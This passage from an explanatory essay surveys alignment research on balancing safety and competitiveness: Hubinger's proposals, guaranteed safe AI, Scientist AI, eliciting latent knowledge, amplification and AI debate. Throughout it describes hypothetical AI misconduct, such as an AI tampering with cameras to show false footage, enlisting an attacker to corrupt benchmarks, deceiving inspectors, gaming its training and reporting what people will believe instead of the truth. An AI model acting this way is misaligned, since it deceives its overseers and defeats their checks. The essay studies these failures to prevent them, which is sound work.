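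*My research methodology* gives an example of how hard it can be for developers to meet both demands. An AI watches a great deal of video and learns its own model of physics, which is too complicated for people to check even with AI assistants. The model predicts things that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. These predictions are valuable and have no close substitute, so developers who refuse to rely on the model lose to those who do. But if developers rely on it, the AI may pick a plan in which computers out of view take control of the cameras and show people false but pleasing footage, and nobody can tell that the plan is bad.

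The developers could leave the model alone if only safety mattered, or use it if only competitiveness did. Under both requirements, neither choice is acceptable until someone finds a way to learn what the model knows about the computers. Requiring both therefore gives researchers a specific problem to work on, which they could otherwise avoid by giving up the predictions.

### Eleven proposals in 2020

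In May 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared eleven proposals and judged each one's alignment and competitiveness separately. He divided alignment into outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that pursued its training objective, and inner alignment, which is whether training will produce such a model.

He also divided competitiveness into two parts. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the whole lead, and performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. The training test is looser than Christiano's, because a team two years ahead could spend eighteen months on alignment and still pass.

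The table gives Hubinger's main doubts about four of the proposals, as they stood when his example of a successful predictive model was GPT-2. He based them on reasoning about what might go wrong, not on measurements.

| Proposal in 2020 | Doubt about alignment | Doubt about training cost | Doubt about usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools: reward an agent for honesty and cooperation, then inspect it | A deceptive model could fool the inspectors | Training in complex environments could cost much more than language modelling | The environment has to teach every skill people want |
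| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight: train a model to imitate a person who can consult the model, and inspect it regularly | A model could start hiding its deception before an inspection catches it | Models might not be transparent enough to pass | People may be unable to break some hard tasks into easier ones |
| Microscope AI: train a predictor, study what it has learned and let people act on the knowledge | It may be impossible to separate prediction from goal-directed search | Extracting the knowledge could be expensive | Better-informed people may not be able to replace AI agents |
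| STEM AI: train only on science, engineering and mathematics | The model could create other models that think about forbidden subjects | Technical problems could prove harder to learn than other tasks | The system can't help to align other AI systems |

Microscope AI and STEM AI are meant to be safer because they do less. Microscope AI produces no agents, and STEM AI learns nothing about people, which should make deceiving them harder. Hubinger thought performance was perhaps the biggest open question about microscope AI and one of the biggest obstacles for STEM AI. But he thought a system confined to technical problems might still cure major diseases or make its owners rich, and that microscope AI might be enough if people mostly wanted help with a few large decisions.

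The reinforcement learning proposal gives up less, since an agent can in principle learn any task for which someone can build an environment. But Hubinger thought people inspecting a finished model would be unlikely to catch it if it was actively trying to trick them.

He left open whether powerful AI would need reinforcement learning at all, and the competitiveness of microscope AI depends largely on the answer. Since then, demand has shifted towards agents. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants to build AI on a predictor without goals, acknowledged that agents with goals are what the world is "demanding and building". A ban on agents therefore looks like a greater competitive disadvantage now than it might have in 2020. Christiano had this kind of change in mind when he warned against methods that forbid a technique.

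### Keeping assurance through verification

Some researchers would start with assurance of safety and then try to make it more competitive. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They argue that developers of dangerous AI should likewise have to show that it is safe, and that tests alone can't show this. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

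Their alternative has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a laboratory that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease. The specification would rule out sequences that could be used to make a pathogen, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from each approved sequence was below a set limit.

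Developers can train the underlying AI however they like. It can even be opaque, since the verifier may check only its outputs. This avoids the widened worst case, but it limits the work the AI can do, because somebody has to write a specification for each kind of task. Engineers routinely write specifications for collision avoidance in robots. Nobody knows how to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything.

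A proof is also only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note, a system with a proof for $n$ steps will meet its specification in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in a million per step, the chance of making no errors is 99% over 10,000 steps but only 37% over a million. One suggestion is to deploy a system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This would strengthen the guarantee but mean more verification and interruptions.

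Dalrymple and colleagues don't think they are giving up on competitiveness. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when people write specifications and develop ways to verify them, after which checking each new AI should take much less work. If so, the overhead could even meet Christiano's sublinear condition. But this depends on old specifications remaining useful as AI takes on new kinds of work. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe their approach as more expensive than ordinary evaluations, and recommend funding both.

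*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that such techniques can't yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave. The history of the best-known attempt to put them into practice suggests that cost and timing matter too. In early 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published its plan for Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in the middle of that year with David Dalrymple as director. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work with mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

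By November 2025 Dalrymple had cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialized AI for this purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning into verification tools, and now aims to protect society by making software, hardware and infrastructure more secure.

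A gatekeeper may still work. AI that is better at writing proofs should make verification easier, and ARIA is counting on this. But the original plan needed many countries to accept the same restriction on their most powerful systems, and the programme's leaders no longer expect that to happen in time. A method that developers would adopt for their own reasons wouldn't have needed that agreement.

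### Restricting the AI itself

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers train a different kind of system, called Scientist AI, whose core is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguishes "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people say without imitating them. The key restriction is that developers may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data but never for what happens after people use its predictions. This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a system for its effects on the world, which Bengio blames for AI systems acquiring goals that nobody chose.

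The paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors among random ones that score about equally well on the training objective, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a billion such predictors is dangerous and training makes them at most a thousand times more common. The risk is then at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because a serious catastrophe would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is probably small because nothing in training rewards those errors. But they haven't measured either number in a real system. If training made dangerous predictors a billion times more common, the bound in this example would be 1, which rules nothing out.

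The result is also narrower than what Christiano asks for. It doesn't cover attackers who craft the questions, errors caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Developers would give up a technique their competitors use in exchange for a conditional assurance about one component.

Bengio argues that the high stakes justify accepting this. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can be sure the companies' current methods will fail, but that even a 1% chance of something terrible is unacceptable to him. Someone who agrees has a good reason to give something up for better odds, even without a complete guarantee.

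A filter withholds any of the predictor's answers if releasing it seems more dangerous than staying silent by more than a set threshold. The system never answers anything if the threshold is low enough, which makes it as safe and useless as the spreadsheet, and it answers everything if the threshold is high enough. Bengio thinks society should choose the threshold, so his design still leaves people to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety.

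Developers face a similar choice in training. Bengio said the mathematical guarantee requires training a model from scratch, which is expensive. Adapting an existing model would be much cheaper and, he thinks, probably fine in practice, but it would lose the guarantee. His organization, LawZero, had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and expected hundreds of millions from governments. He hopes to use this funding to persuade companies to spend the billions that a full-sized system would cost.

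Bengio doesn't accept that Scientist AI has to be weaker. It would use nearly the same data and network designs as today's models, and he has started to extend the mathematics to agents. If experiments support him, Scientist AI would be an attempt to meet both demands. Until then, it is stronger evidence that restricting a system can make a safety argument possible than that the restricted system can compete.

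### Slowing everyone down

An expensive method is easier to adopt if every developer has to use it or if nobody builds the most dangerous systems for a while. Carlsmith uses the term "costly non-failure" for avoiding loss of control of AI without getting the main benefits of superintelligence. He would prefer to get those benefits too, but thinks people should accept this outcome if necessary and keep open the option of giving up or delaying some of the benefits.

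He also describes less drastic possibilities. People might get most of the benefits from narrower AI, or from many fast systems only slightly more capable than humans. Or they might build superintelligent agents but use them only for a few tasks, such as mathematical research, under tight restrictions. In these cases they would manage the danger without an alignment method that meets Christiano's standard.

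This is a strong argument against treating the standard as a condition for survival. But a restriction has to last as long as the danger does, and Carlsmith points out that holding back now may leave people no better prepared later. They would also give up the help that advanced AI could provide with the next stage of the transition.

Verification might make agreements more durable. Dalrymple and colleagues point to nuclear treaties, which countries could accept partly because they could check on one another, and suggest that proofs of safety could do the same for AI. Such proofs would help only if governments wanted an agreement, and the change of plan at ARIA is a reason for doubt, at least in the near term. Christiano also expects any delay to last months or years, so he wants researchers to have a method ready before it ends.

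### Keeping competitiveness and betting on generalization

The opposite approach is to train AI in whatever way works best and look for changes that make good behaviour more likely without making the system worse. Christiano describes the central version in the comments on *Returning to ARC*. Researchers adjust the parts of training that don't affect competitiveness and study how each adjustment affects how a model generalizes, meaning how it behaves in situations it wasn't trained on. For example, they might change the tasks used in reinforcement learning, or train a model on documents about how it should behave.

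The alignment tax is close to zero because researchers choose only adjustments that barely reduce competitiveness. Any developer can adopt them without waiting for its rivals. Researchers can also run experiments to find out which networks training usually produces, rather than having to rule out every network it might conceivably produce.

Christiano thinks there is only a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control stop working before AI is broadly superhuman. In the other 70–80% of cases, they could work in principle, but he thinks developers might still apply them badly enough to lose control. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, since a researcher could instead try to get more out of existing methods.

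He worries that these methods may all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five methods, each with a 25% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 0.1%. If all five depend on the same fact about how networks generalize, that chance is 25%. Very capable models might game their training by doing whatever it is most likely to reinforce, whether or not anyone intended it. If they do this however developers adjust the details of training, more adjustments of the same kind won't help.

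Monitoring has a similar weakness. Christiano writes that even optimists about monitoring typically expect it to fail once people can't recognize malicious behaviour that an untrusted AI points out to them. Developers might still discover that a model was misaligned, but they might have no good way to fix it.

One commenter thought Christiano was much too generous, arguing that no alignment technique companies use has a chance of working on much more capable AI, and that most of what people call alignment research is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour. The commenter added that different companies' models had caused security incidents at similar rates, although the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano replied that he gave these changes a higher probability of helping, but didn't argue the point further.

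Similar incident rates would be some evidence that the low-overhead adjustments do little. They would be weaker evidence about what those adjustments could achieve, because Christiano thinks developers could push existing methods much harder than they do now.

### What "break down" means in 2026

The same commenter asked how existing methods could scale to superhuman AI when they hadn't aligned the AI of 2026. Christiano answered that methods break down only when developers can't use them to get competitive work from AI without a takeover.

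This combines both demands in one test. A method fails if the only way to keep an AI under control is to confine it so tightly that it does little useful work, and it also fails if the AI does excellent work and then seizes power. But the test is easier to pass than the 2017 standard, because a method could pass even if the AI sometimes cheated or caused serious harm without taking over, and even if the cost of aligning it didn't shrink towards zero as a share of the total cost.

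The test concerns what a method can do when developers use it well. Christiano believes current systems won't take over, which would mean that existing methods haven't broken down by this definition. A breakdown also doesn't have to end in disaster, because people might find a new method or agree not to build AI they can't control. Christiano gives similar odds to existing methods breaking down and to an AI takeover, but he says this is partly a coincidence.

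ARC is preparing for cases where existing methods fail. Christiano distinguishes two ways to influence how a model behaves outside training. Developers can train it to do well in the situations they have, and adjust the training process in the hope that it will behave well elsewhere. Alternatively, they can find a way to score its behaviour in situations they can't stage in a laboratory, and train it directly on that score. ARC is attempting the second approach by using models' internal structure to predict what they will do.

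He says ARC's methods would probably work even if competitive reinforcement learning always produced models that game their training. Developers could then keep using the most effective training available, even if it reliably produces badly motivated models, because ARC's methods are meant to correct for this. He applies the competitiveness requirement to ARC's own work too, and is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as the training process it is meant to explain.

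ARC's approach still depends partly on ordinary generalization. Christiano concedes that ARC will have to describe the real world using machine-learned hypotheses, which will have to generalize well. He also doesn't recommend that everyone work to this standard. He calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan, but thinks the large majority of alignment research should go into scientific understanding, with a smaller effort to develop fundamentally new methods.

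## How did proposed methods fail the test on paper?

Before ARC tried to predict models' behaviour from their internal structure, Christiano and his colleagues worked through a series of other methods. They rejected each as a complete solution because they found a plausible story in which it produced a misaligned or uncompetitive system.

*My research methodology* describes how Christiano tests algorithms on paper. He keeps a collection of algorithms and a collection of failure stories. If he has no story against some class of algorithms, he looks for one that would break the whole class. If he can't find one, he fills in the details of a particular algorithm, because precise algorithms are easier to break than vague ones. If a precise algorithm still has no failure story, somebody should build it and see how it works.

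More often, every algorithm on his list looks doomed, and he tries to design a new one that works in the stories where the others failed. When he runs out of ideas, he adds detail to the stories to check whether they contradict themselves or anything he knows. Sometimes this leads him to explicitly assume something about the world that rules a story out. If the stories remain plausible, he tries to combine them into a general explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he would count as a second kind of success.

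One commenter doubted that this makes research faster. Researchers can reject an algorithm with a single story, but to accept one they have to deal with every plausible story, which the commenter thought would require understanding how the algorithm actually behaves.

### Human feedback

Christiano's first example is the unaligned benchmark, in which an AI's search can lead it to tamper with the cameras. The predictive model represents the world more accurately than the raters do, so it can predict the effects of steps whose danger they miss. A faked video can also look better than a video of any future that could really happen, so a thorough search will select it.

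He tested the story by making it more specific. In this version, the AI's job is to design a computing cluster. It sets configuration files that create a security hole nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The attacker then corrupts the benchmarks the developers use to judge the cluster.

Christiano didn't know whether this kind of failure would happen. He thought it was pretty likely eventually, but that it might take a long time. He rejected human feedback as a worst-case solution because he could find no contradiction in the story of how it could fail. That is little evidence of how soon systems trained on human ratings will fail in practice.

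### Iterated amplification

If human raters miss things, developers can give them AI assistants. Iterated amplification is a way to train those assistants without already having a trustworthy AI that is smarter than people.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, starts from a trade-off. An AI that developers reward for results can find better strategies than any person would, but it may exploit flaws in how they measure those results. An AI that copies a person is less risky but can't do much that the person couldn't. With amplification, the AI still learns by copying, but what it copies becomes more capable each time.

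First, a person trains an AI assistant to do what the person would do, then works with several copies of it. For a personal assistant's job, one copy might schedule meetings while another balances the budget. This team makes better decisions than the person alone, but it is slow and expensive. Developers therefore train a new assistant to reproduce the team's decisions quickly, give the person copies of it, and repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, improved in a similar way. A slow search found better moves than its neural network suggested, and the network then learned to predict the search's choices.

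A commenter worked out how fast the team grows. Suppose the person always uses two copies and the first assistant is useless. Let $N_n$ be the number of people whose combined work the assistant imitates after $n$ rounds. Then

$$N_{n+1} = 2N_n + 1, \quad N_0 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N_n = 2^n - 1.$$

If the copying is perfect at every round, then after twenty rounds the assistant imitates a team of about a million people, though the person has only had to divide a question and combine two answers.

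The safety argument is that, in each round, if the person and the assistants are aligned, the team should be too, and an assistant that only copies the team should inherit this. According to the summary, both steps have to preserve alignment, and some people must be able to solve arbitrarily hard problems by delegating. The finished assistant should cost about as much to run as any other trained model, because only its training is unusual, but the summary leaves open how much that training would cost.

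In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried the method on five small puzzles. In one, the model gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to find where an item ends up after up to 64 shuffles. This question is easy to divide, since one can ask where the item is after 32 shuffles and then where 32 more would take it. A hand-written program divided up the questions in place of a person.

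Four processes ran at once. The program answered questions with the model's help and recorded each decision. A second network learned to imitate those decisions. That network worked with the model to answer many more questions. The model trained on those answers.

The model trained with amplification learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers from the start. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question because the system had to generate its own answers to learn from.

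If that doubling persisted at every scale, amplification would fail Christiano's sublinear condition. But the comparison favors ordinary training, which used correct answers that wouldn't exist for the tasks amplification is meant for. The results are evidence that the training can be stable and fairly efficient when somebody knows how to divide the task. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. The experiments also didn't test whether a model trained this way could turn against its developers.

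### Inaccessible information

In the failure story for amplification, an AI acquires knowledge that people have no way to ask for. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) gives the example of a model trained to predict what Alice will say next. The model may learn in detail what she is thinking, because that helps it predict her words. Developers can check its predictions against what she says, but they can't check its reports of her thoughts.

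Roughly, Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on information they can check also reports it correctly without further training. Other information is inaccessible. For example, what your bank statement will show next month is accessible, but how much money you really have might not be, if someone could tamper with the statement.

Even a very large team of assistants might not be able to work out everything the AI knows. Rohin Shah recalled a translation example that shows why in the comments on *My research methodology*. Suppose a model learns a language from an enormous library, and its overseers speak only some other language. They could try having a different group of assistants study each half of the library and then combining their findings. Christiano explained that the intermediate findings would be too large for the trained assistant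 to memorize and would take too much computation to work out again for each question. The team could therefore never pass this knowledge on to the assistant it trains.

Developers must then either trust a model they can't check or give up its knowledge. To show how much they could lose by giving it up, Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on some easily measured number. The company would erode whatever it didn't measure, such as the quality of its code and the goodwill of its customers.

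Training the model to answer questions about inaccessible facts doesn't obviously help. Developers can reward plausible, consistent answers, but a model can earn that reward by predicting which answer its trainers will like best. This may be simpler to learn than translating everything it has learned into human terms.

### Imitative generalization

Imitative generalization was Christiano's attempt to get at this knowledge in a form that people can use. Instead of letting gradient descent find an unreadable model, developers search for a set of notes $z$ that a person, perhaps with AI assistants, can understand. The notes have to seem plausible to the person and help the person predict the data. If $P_H(z)$ is how plausible the person finds the notes, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability that the person, using the notes, gives to the correct answer $y_i$ in case $x_i$, the search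 looks for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big].$$

Suppose the data are recordings of engines, and every faulty engine happened to be recorded in the same echoing workshop. A neural network might learn that an echo means a fault. The note "an echo means a fault" would fit the recordings as well as "a knocking sound means a fault", but a person would find it much less plausible, so the search would choose the note about knocking. People could then use the notes to judge new recordings, and developers could train a fast model to copy their judgments.

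Christiano's failure story is about notes that describe the world in terms of atoms. They predict every pixel of a video, but nothing in them identifies which atoms make up a camera or a person. Suppose somebody adds a statement $b$ that makes this connection. The person can now answer useful questions, but the predicted pixels stay the same. The only change in the score comes from the plausibility term:

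$$\log P_H(z, b) - \log P_H(z) = \log P_H(b \mid z) \le 0.$$

If the person thought $b$ had a one-in-a-million chance of being right, adding it would lower the score by about 14 points (using natural logarithms) and gain nothing. The search therefore leaves out the facts people need to tell whether someone has hacked the camera.

When Christiano examined this story more closely, he found that it was impossible as told, because a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But he could repair the story by having the AI use shortcuts for parts of the world. Those shortcuts could still rely on concepts that people don't share, and the search would still have no reason to include a translation. He concluded that something like this could probably happen, though he had included the story partly to show how far he would stretch "plausible".

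Developers could reward notes that also answer questions about cameras and people, but they would need to know the right answers, which they don't know in the dangerous cases.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu addressed this remaining difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report ARC published in December 2021. They asked how to train a model to report what it knows about events that no camera shows.

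"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with more equipment than any person could operate. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out the series whose predicted footage people would like best. It might find a series that swaps the diamond for a fake. Since it predicted the footage correctly, it presumably has some internal record of the swap.

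The first proposal is to add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it stays honest in harder ones.

A reporter can do well in this training in at least two ways. A direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage. They give the same answers unless the footage would fool a person, and the training set contains no cases like that. If people labelled some cases wrongly, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

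ARC split its usual routine into two roles to find a method that reliably produces the translator. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that method could produce a bad reporter. The builder can argue that the situation is implausible or propose a better method. For simplicity, the breaker usually assumes that both the predictor and the person reason with networks of linked probabilities. Real models would be messier, but a worst-case method has to handle this simple case too.

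A solution also has to be competitive. Training has to use about as much computation as training the unaligned system, and the finished model has to run about as fast and do its original job about as well.

In one round, the builder suggests having AI assistants help people learn as much as possible about the vault. People could then label harder cases correctly, and a reporter that simulates an unaided person would start to get answers wrong. For the sake of argument, the report assumes that amplification or debate (training AI systems to argue opposing sides in front of a human judge) would make the assistants honest.

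The breaker answers that gradient descent may discover things with fewer resources than any process that also explains them to people. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might cost much more to train. On a competitive budget, people would learn only some of what the predictor has learned, and a reporter could simulate the best-informed person that budget could produce. If the vault AI then tampered with the camera using physics that this person didn't understand, the reporter would still answer that the diamond was safe. A developer with a much larger budget might teach people the missing physics, so this counterexample depends on the competitiveness requirement.

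Another suggestion is to prefer simpler reporters. Training would choose the reporter $r$ that minimizes

$$L(r) + \lambda\, C(r),$$

where $L$ measures its wrong answers, $C$ is its complexity and $\lambda$ sets how much complexity counts. If the translator and the simulator both answer every training question correctly, the simpler one wins. At first this seems to favour the translator, since the simulator has to contain an entire model of how a person thinks.

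But the simulator's complexity depends only on the person, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. To count the people in a room, a translator might have to start from rigid objects in one predictor, molecules in a stronger one, and atoms in one stronger still. Translating may eventually become more complicated than simulating a person. The method could therefore work well on today's models and fail on larger ones, which Christiano's scalability requirement was meant to prevent. The report describes a penalty on the reporter's computation time as more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but it gives a possible counterexample to that too.

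Readers also proposed and challenged methods in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center post that announced the work. One reader proposed matching the AI's picture of the world to a person's by checking whether the two lead to the same future observations. A reply described a box that simulates what the person expects to see and feeds it to the camera, so that the tampered world would match the good one exactly. The first commenter objected that something in the real world could still disrupt the box, so an accurate predictor would give different predictions for the two cases.

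When the report came out, Christiano put the chance that the problem has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Another 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000.

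ARC gave prizes to proposals that it thought dealt with every counterexample already published. It then described a new counterexample to each of the six prize-winning approaches.

| Approach | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the reporter when its answers help another AI | True answers carry useful information about the world | The reporter hides a code in its answers to questions that people can't settle |
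| Require small changes in the world to cause only small changes in the answers | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly once tampering becomes too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
| Penalize the reporter for reading too many parts of the predictor | The truth may be stored in fewer places than everything the camera shows | Sometimes it takes less information to tell what a person will believe than what is true |
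| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Compression could remove the details needed to guess what a person will believe | The most compact summary may be a description of the person's beliefs |
| Change the predictor's state until one answer changes, then check that the other answers still make sense | Changing a real fact should have realistic consequences | The reporter detects that somebody has altered the state and makes up consistent answers |
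| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Updating an honest reporter should be easier than replacing it with a dishonest one | A stronger predictor may start using a completely different way of predicting |

The last approach resembles a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because each later update is small. ARC replied that a new way of predicting might need a whole new translator, even if the predictor relied on it only slightly at first. Adding a human simulator for the new part could then be easier than adding an honest translator.

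The winning proposals didn't solve the problem, but some of the new counterexamples required more pessimistic assumptions than the earlier ones. To defeat the best versions of the first approach, for example, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its code efficiently even after developers had removed variations in wording and checked the answers for consistency.

People searched less widely than the number of entries suggests. The Alignment Research Center reported that most submissions explored ideas it had already considered, and that the submissions were more alike than it had expected. So the 197 failures are weaker evidence that no solution exists than 197 unrelated failures would be. A reader who later reviewed the announcement wrote that, as far as they knew, the problem was still open.

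### When is a failure story good enough?

These verdicts all depend on what counts as a plausible story of failure. If any story that doesn't contradict itself were enough, researchers could reject every algorithm by supposing that training goes wrong in some unforeseen way. In ARC's stricter game, Christiano and colleagues required the breaker to describe a bad reporter that training might produce, and to argue that it gives a clearly wrong answer to a simple question despite knowing the right one. For example, the AI only has to report that the diamond is gone, not explain how a thief took it.

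One of the researchers conceded in the comments on the announcement that they had no precise definition of an unambiguous question. The researcher wasn't very worried, because it was still easy to find cases where the proposed algorithms obviously failed.

The commenter who ranked five standards of caution raised the same problem. If plausibility is defined loosely enough, Christiano's standard becomes the next stricter one, which counts anything physically possible, and if it is defined strictly, the standard becomes the next weaker one, which asks only that failure not be the most likely outcome. Christiano described the strictest standard, a written argument that the scheme won't fail, as a later stage of the same work. After researchers have searched long enough without finding a story of how the scheme could fail, they can ask why such stories seem impossible and try to turn the answer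 into an argument. He expected experiments to replace much of the theory as researchers moved toward such an argument.

Wei Dai, a commenter with a background in cryptography, asked why Christiano wasn't much more pessimistic, given that field's history of systems that had security proofs but turned out to be insecure. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a real system before anyone builds it, and that the systems fail mainly because people don't give security enough priority. He admitted that studying cases where experts' analyses had been subtly wrong might change his mind. Before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he would also want proofs of whatever properties researchers could prove, tests on hostile inputs, and experiments that made the training conditions as bad as possible.

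Shah asked how Christiano decides that a story is compelling enough to stop defending an algorithm and look for another. People had raised the translation problem early on, and Shah thought the essay on inaccessible information mostly stated the same objection more clearly. Christiano replied that he had "a pretty low bar".

Christiano said he didn't think amplification was ever at a point where nobody could tell a story about how it might fail, except perhaps while he was halfway through writing one early post about it. He remembered discussing the translation example at a workshop in about 2016, when he hoped the learning itself could take place inside the team of assistants. Until the middle of 2017 he thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he had decided it needed more fundamental additions.

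He gave several reasons for the delay. He had moved to more applied work in 2016, there were too many possible problems to give each the attention it deserved, and he needed many examples to see what worst-case safety required. He also saw no clear line between heavily changing an algorithm and inventing a new one. A colleague at OpenAI worried less about these problems, partly because the colleague wanted a method good enough to work in practice.

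The amplification experiments came out in October 2018, months after Christiano had concluded that the method was incomplete. In June 2020, in the essay that set out the method's main failure story, he still called amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up". He would reject a method as a complete solution because of a failure story, but could still think it was the best one to build.

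## Can debate between AI systems give a guarantee at bounded cost?

In its report on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC assumed for the sake of argument that debate could make AI assistants honest. Other researchers have tried to prove when this is true and what resources it requires, so debate is the closest any alignment technique has come to provably meeting both of Christiano's demands.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge. The game is zero-sum, so each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only this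 last point, without hearing every argument about beaches and weather.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, developers can train a model to play both sides of a debate and expect it to learn honesty. The trained model can answer without holding a debate. Developers can also use any network design, which Irving and colleagues wanted so that safe methods could compete with unsafe ones. Most of the alignment tax would then come from training.

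They also proved that, with perfect play, a judge who does a modest (polynomial) amount of work can get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, Alice states how many primes are below $2^{100}$ and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. After a hundred rounds of halving, the judge checks whether a single number is prime.

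But Bob has to know which half-count is wrong, and finding out could take an enormous amount of computation. The theorem doesn't account for this because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in studying how many bits of a debate the judge must read. If a circuit of $s$ logic gates can answer the question, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. The human share of the tax can therefore be tiny, but neither result limits the machines' share.

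### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (2020) described tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found fixes for several kinds of cheating. To stop debaters from changing what they meant, for instance, they let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. But they had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that reach a false conclusion through a flaw neither debater can find.

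Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into two parts, then splitting each part in two, and so on for 20 levels. Her argument has $2^{20}$, or about a million, small steps, and one of them is wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell which half contains the mistake, so he has to guess at every level. His chance of reaching the wrong step is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}050{,}000}.$$

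To have a 95% chance of exposing Alice, they would need about 3.1 million debates, each ending in a human judgement. Having people check every step once would take less work. Bob could instead use more computation to find the mistake himself, but this may take more than he has. For example, a fast test can show that a very large number isn't prime. If Alice claims that it has no factors below some number $X$ and none above it, Bob knows that one of these claims is false. But if he could always tell which, he could find the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

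The judge can't reject every long argument that someone says contains an error, because an honest Alice might give a million correct steps and a dishonest Bob could claim that one of them is wrong but that he doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might recognize the factoring trick, because finding factors is obviously hard. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they saw no easy way to tell correct arguments from flawed ones.

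They also gave a method for making such arguments. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. If the debater does this with ten independent claims and the answer is wrong, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand, so the debater almost certainly has some false premises to build on, without needing to know which they are.

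Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power could establish little more by debating than by writing out the whole argument for someone to check. They thought iterated amplification might have the same limitation.

### Writing out the whole argument

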